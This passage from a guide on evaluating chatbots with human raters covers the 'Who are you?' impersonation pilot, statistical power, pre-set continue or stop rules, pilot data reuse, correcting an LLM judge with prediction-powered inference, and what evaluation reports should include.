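*Who are you?*, published in 2026 by researchers at the University of Illinois, is a good example of how to report an inconclusive result. It introduces the Personal Imitation Game, which tests whether a chatbot can pass for a particular person. An interrogator who knows that person personally chats for up to ten minutes with two partners, the real person and an impersonator.

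The researchers built a system to imitate the paper's lead author, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a personality test, a description of the author's writing style, a short autobiography and an archive of 434,085 messages. They tested it on 20 of the author's friends, in ten pairs, without telling them that an AI was involved. In ten rounds, the system took the author's place while one friend tried to impersonate him and another, the interrogator, had to pick out the real author. The interrogators chose the system in seven of these rounds. In 20 other rounds, the system competed against the author himself, and the interrogators chose the author in 13.

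Neither result differs significantly from the 50 percent expected from guessing. The interval is 40 to 89 percent for 7 out of 10 (p = 0.34) and 43 to 82 percent for 13 out of 20 (p = 0.26). The results therefore don't establish that the AI imitates a man better than his friends do but worse than he plays himself, although readers could easily take them that way. The researchers state the lack of significance in both the abstract and the results, and they present the game itself as their main contribution.

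The pilot had little chance of reaching significance. Interrogators would have had to choose the system over a friend in at least 9 of 10 rounds, or 15 of 20. If their true rate of choosing it were 70 percent, only about 15 percent of ten-round studies would produce a significant result. For 80 percent power, the researchers would need about 47 independent rounds if the true rate were 70 percent, and 85 if it were 65 percent. All the rounds also concerned one man, so adding more rounds about him wouldn't show how well the method works for other people.

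Interrogators chose the system in 70 percent of the rounds against a friend but only 35 percent of those against the author. The researchers advise caution about attributing the drop to the author's presence, because the two sets of rounds had overlapping participants and different topics, and the author had to keep up two chats at once in the second set.

Unlike the win rates, the interviews can guide a revision of the system. Friends said that it overused emojis, repeated "Yo bruh" and didn't push back when someone called it incompetent.

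The study also shows why a team should keep checking decisions it made in a pilot. The researchers had limited rounds to ten minutes because, in an earlier trial with a 20-minute limit, interrogators consistently decided within ten. Yet in the later test with only human players, 28 of 30 rounds lasted the full ten minutes. People may use whatever time they have, but some may have needed longer.

### Rules for continuing, revising or stopping

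Clinical researchers often decide before a pilot what results would lead them to continue, make changes or stop, because after weeks of work they may look for a reason to continue whatever the pilot shows. The following limits are examples for the earlier sampling plan, with 12 annotators and 60 replies of each kind.

| What the team checks | Continue | Revise | Stop this design |
|---|---|---|---|
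| Annotators who pass the quality checks | 10 or more | 7 to 9 | 6 or fewer |
| Misplaced human replies rated informative | 9 or fewer | 10 to 20 | More than 20 |
| Human replies in the right context rated human-like | 51 or more | 42 to 50 | Fewer than 42 |
| Time per judgement | Within the budget | Up to 50 percent over | Further over, with nothing left to cut |
| Main study, with cautious estimates | Affordable | Affordable only for a larger difference | Too expensive for any useful difference |

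Small numbers make such rules imprecise. If 10 of 12 annotators pass the checks, the confidence interval for the true pass rate is 55 to 95 percent. If only half of all potential annotators could pass, 10 or more of 12 would do so about 2 percent of the time, so the result is evidence against a pass rate that low. Wide middle ranges are also sensible, so that one careless annotator can't end a project.

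The rules avoid follow-up bias because none of them depends on whether the new chatbot beat the old one. A poor result for the new chatbot may be a reason to improve it before paying for a large study, but it doesn't show that the study's design is bad.

After a revision, the team can skip the test on fresh conversations only if the change can't plausibly affect the answers, as with a correction to the payment page.

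### When to keep the pilot's data

Adding annotators' answers from the pilot to the main study saves money, but it is safe only if the team planned it from the start. The questions, guideline, type of annotators, method of choosing contexts and version of the chatbot must also stay the same. Clinical researchers call a pilot whose data are included in the main results an internal pilot, and one whose data are kept separate an external pilot.

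Deciding whether to keep the pilot's data after seeing the results can make equally good chatbots look different. Suppose two chatbots each pass about 70 percent of the time, and the pilot has 60 different contexts for each. If the team keeps the pilot's data only when the new chatbot is ahead, its average lead in the pilots they keep will be nearly 7 points. Adding these data to the main study will make the new chatbot look better than it is.

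After an internal pilot, the team can adjust the size of the main study if it looks only at overall variation, exclusions and costs. If it also wants to stop early when one chatbot is clearly ahead, it needs a statistical method designed for repeated looks at the data, because each extra look is another chance to find a difference by luck.

Most first pilots of a new chatbot question should stay external, because they are mainly meant to find things to change. The replies they collect can still be used as practice items or, as described earlier, to check whether annotators' standards have shifted.

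### Checking and correcting an automatic judge

The pilot's human labels can show whether it is worthwhile to have an LLM judge most of the replies in the main study. The team gives the LLM the same replies and questions that people rated, then counts how many replies the LLM passes but people fail, and how many it fails but people pass. Overall agreement isn't enough, since it can be high simply because most replies pass.

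Even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading pass rate if it makes one kind of error more often. A method called prediction-powered inference corrects this by combining a large set of automatic labels with a smaller set of human ones:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate) on the small set

Suppose the judge passes 80 percent of 5,000 replies. On 300 other replies, the judge passes 80 percent and people pass 70 percent. The corrected rate is 80 + (70 − 80) = 70 percent. The judge's leniency cancels out as long as the 300 replies are a random sample of the same kind of replies as the 5,000.

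The correction doesn't automatically make the result more precise. Its variance is approximately

variance = variance of the judge's labels ÷ 5,000 + variance of (human label − judge's label) ÷ 300

If the judge wrongly passes 15 percent of replies and wrongly fails 5 percent, the margin of error is about 5.1 points. It would be 5.2 points with the 300 human labels alone, so the 5,000 automatic labels add almost nothing. A more accurate judge that wrongly passes 4 percent and wrongly fails 2 percent would reduce the margin to 3.0 points, about the same as using 900 human labels.

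A refinement gives a weak judge less weight, which reduces the margin in the first case to about 4.6 points. With this version and a very large number of automatic labels, the value of the human labels depends on the correlation r between the two:

equivalent human labels = actual human labels ÷ (1 − r²)

The highest correlation with human ratings that Subasic and colleagues found for their LLM judges was 0.40. Adding a judge with that correlation would make 300 human labels only about as informative as 360. With a correlation of 0.9, they would be as informative as nearly 1,600. A team can therefore measure this correlation in its pilot to decide whether an automatic judge would save enough work to justify setting it up.

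When comparing two chatbots, the team needs a separate human-labelled sample of replies from each, because the judge's errors may favour one of them. For example, a judge that favours long replies would pass too many from the wordier chatbot, and using the same correction for both would leave much of that advantage in place. The team also shouldn't calculate the correction from the labels it used to improve the judge's prompt, since the judge will look more accurate on those replies than on new ones.

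The pilot is usually too small to provide the correction. With 60 labelled replies and the weaker judge, the margin of error would be about 11 points, so the main study needs several hundred human labels. The corrected rate will also be less meaningful if the people labelling the replies are asked a poor question.

### What to report

Many evaluations leave out details that other researchers need to interpret or repeat them. Of the experiments that Card and colleagues reviewed, 34 percent omitted the number of ratings per item, 28 percent omitted the total number of workers, and 7 percent omitted the number of items.

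Braggaar and colleagues learned how much such gaps matter when they repeated the comparison of rating scales described earlier. They confirmed five of the eight findings they checked. The original researchers had shared their data and part of their analysis code, but not the code for their automatic scores. Braggaar and colleagues tried several readability programs, which gave different results, none exactly matching the original scores. They also had only PDF copies of the four surveys, and retyping each took about four hours. While retyping them, they found that the surveys didn't all contain the same items.

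The researchers' own study shows how many small decisions a report needs to mention. Two people ran out of time on the recruitment site but finished the survey anyway, so one group had 42 participants instead of 40. In another group, the same participant number appeared twice with different answers, and the researchers kept both sets of answers.

Some material can't be published. *Who are you?*, for example, used a processed message archive that was destroyed to protect the nearly 3,000 people who had written to the author, and a version of Gemini that is no longer available. Nobody can rerun the system, but the paper explains what is missing, and the published prompt template shows how the system worked.

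A report on a chatbot pilot should include:

- **Purpose:** what the team wanted to learn, which rules it set in advance for continuing, and what it decided.
- **Questions:** the exact wording and full guideline in the original language, with a translation if necessary.
- **Survey:** a file that others can load into survey software, as well as a readable copy.
- **Replies:** how the team chose contexts, what it filtered out, and the full text of every reply it is allowed to share.
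- **Chatbot:** the exact version, date, prompts and settings.
- **Annotators:** how many took part, how the team recruited, trained and paid them, how many replies each judged, and how many judged each reply.
- **Exclusions:** every person or answer removed, the reason, and the results with and without them.
- **Answers:** each individual answer with an anonymous number for the annotator, so that others can calculate agreement and allow for strictness.
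- **Uncertainty:** an interval for every main percentage, and whether it allows for differences between annotators.
- **Analysis:** the code that turns raw answers into published figures, including any conversion of scores.
- **Automatic judge:** its version and prompt, both kinds of error, and the human labels used to correct it.
- **Changes:** what the team altered after the pilot, and the reason for the size of the main study.
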